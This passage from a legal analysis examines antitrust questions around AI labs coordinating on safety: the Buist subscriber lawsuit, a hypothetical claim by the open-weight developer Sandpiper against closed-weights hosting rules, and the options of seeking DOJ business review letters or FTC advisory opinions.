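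The plaintiffs object only to the agreement between the companies. They do not say that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

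The plaintiffs' theory of harm is a "quality-adjusted overcharge". If, without the agreement, a $20 subscription would have bought a model worth $1 a month more to its users, each subscriber has overpaid by $1 a month. It is difficult to show how good the model would have been. The plaintiffs concede that the agreement, made in September, has not yet affected the products on sale, because development takes months. They argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives. That argument supports their request for an injunction better than their request for treble damages.

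No court appears to have ruled on the complaint as of early December. Levine's latest public account, from 3 October, lists 14 and 15 October as the deadlines for the defendants' responses and 23 December as the date of the first case conference. The judge has not certified a class. In another suit by ChatGPT users, the plaintiffs claimed that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A California federal judge dismissed their antitrust claim in September but refused to send the case to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

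Sandpiper's claim against the labs and hosts would differ from *Buist* in almost every element.

| | *Buist* | Sandpiper |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | Customers of the labs | A competitor of the labs |
| What the labs allegedly limit | Their own progress | What another company can sell |
| Effect on open-weight developers | More time to catch up | Lost access to customers |
| Harm to buyers | Slower improvement for the same price | Fewer choices and higher prices |
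| Hardest thing to prove | How good the models would have been | That the hosts acted together |

Sandpiper could not bring the subscribers' claim itself. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), the Supreme Court observed that American television makers could not recover damages for a conspiracy by their Japanese competitors to charge high prices, because the American companies stood to gain from it. A slowdown by the closed labs would also help Sandpiper. If the best open models are three months behind, the closed labs lose two months, and the open developers keep their pace, the gap shrinks to one month.

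The legal test may also differ. An agreement by competitors to limit their own output may be illegal per se, whereas courts will usually judge a standard that excludes an outsider under the rule of reason. A win for the labs in *Buist* would therefore not make a closed-weights rule lawful. Sandpiper could still use some of the facts, such as OpenAI's confirmation that the three labs had been working together. That confirmation would help show that the labs had the opportunity to agree, although it concerned the pace of development and not open weights.

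### Asking the agencies first

Labs that want a business review letter from the Justice Department must submit their plan in writing and answer follow-up questions. The Department may decline to say whether it would sue. It normally publishes the letter and the request, so Sandpiper could read how the labs had described their rule. Sandpiper could also write to the Department during the review.

A favourable letter can lose its value. In 2015 the Department told the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes the Wi-Fi standard, that it had no plans to challenge a new patent policy. In 2020, under different leadership, the Department sent a much more critical supplement, which it downgraded the next year.

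The FTC's commissioners can issue an advisory opinion on a new or important question. If they later withdraw it, they will not act against a company that disclosed all the facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and promptly stops the conduct. FTC staff can also issue less formal opinions, which do not bind the commissioners.

Both procedures cover only proposed conduct, so the labs could use them for the voting and certification rules of a standards body that has not yet opened, but not for something they are already doing. Neither agency appears to have published a letter or an opinion on an AI safety standard. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports a top US official saying that enforcers need to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem, which seems to invite requests for review. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety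 Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing avenues leave the labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

General guidance would save companies from asking about every plan, but the agencies appear not to have replaced the collaboration guidelines they withdrew in December 2024. Their public inquiry closed on 24 April 2026, and on 1 July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) still described the update to the guidelines as in progress.

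In his comment to the inquiry, Abbott wants new guidelines to state that the agencies will ordinarily not challenge standards work directed at objective technical and safety goals. He would withhold that protection from "exclusionary access rules lacking technical or investment-based justification". A requirement to pass a published test would probably be protected, but a refusal to host any open-weight model, whatever its test results, probably would not. Even if the agencies adopted his proposal, Sandpiper could still sue, because guidelines don't bind private plaintiffs or the courts.
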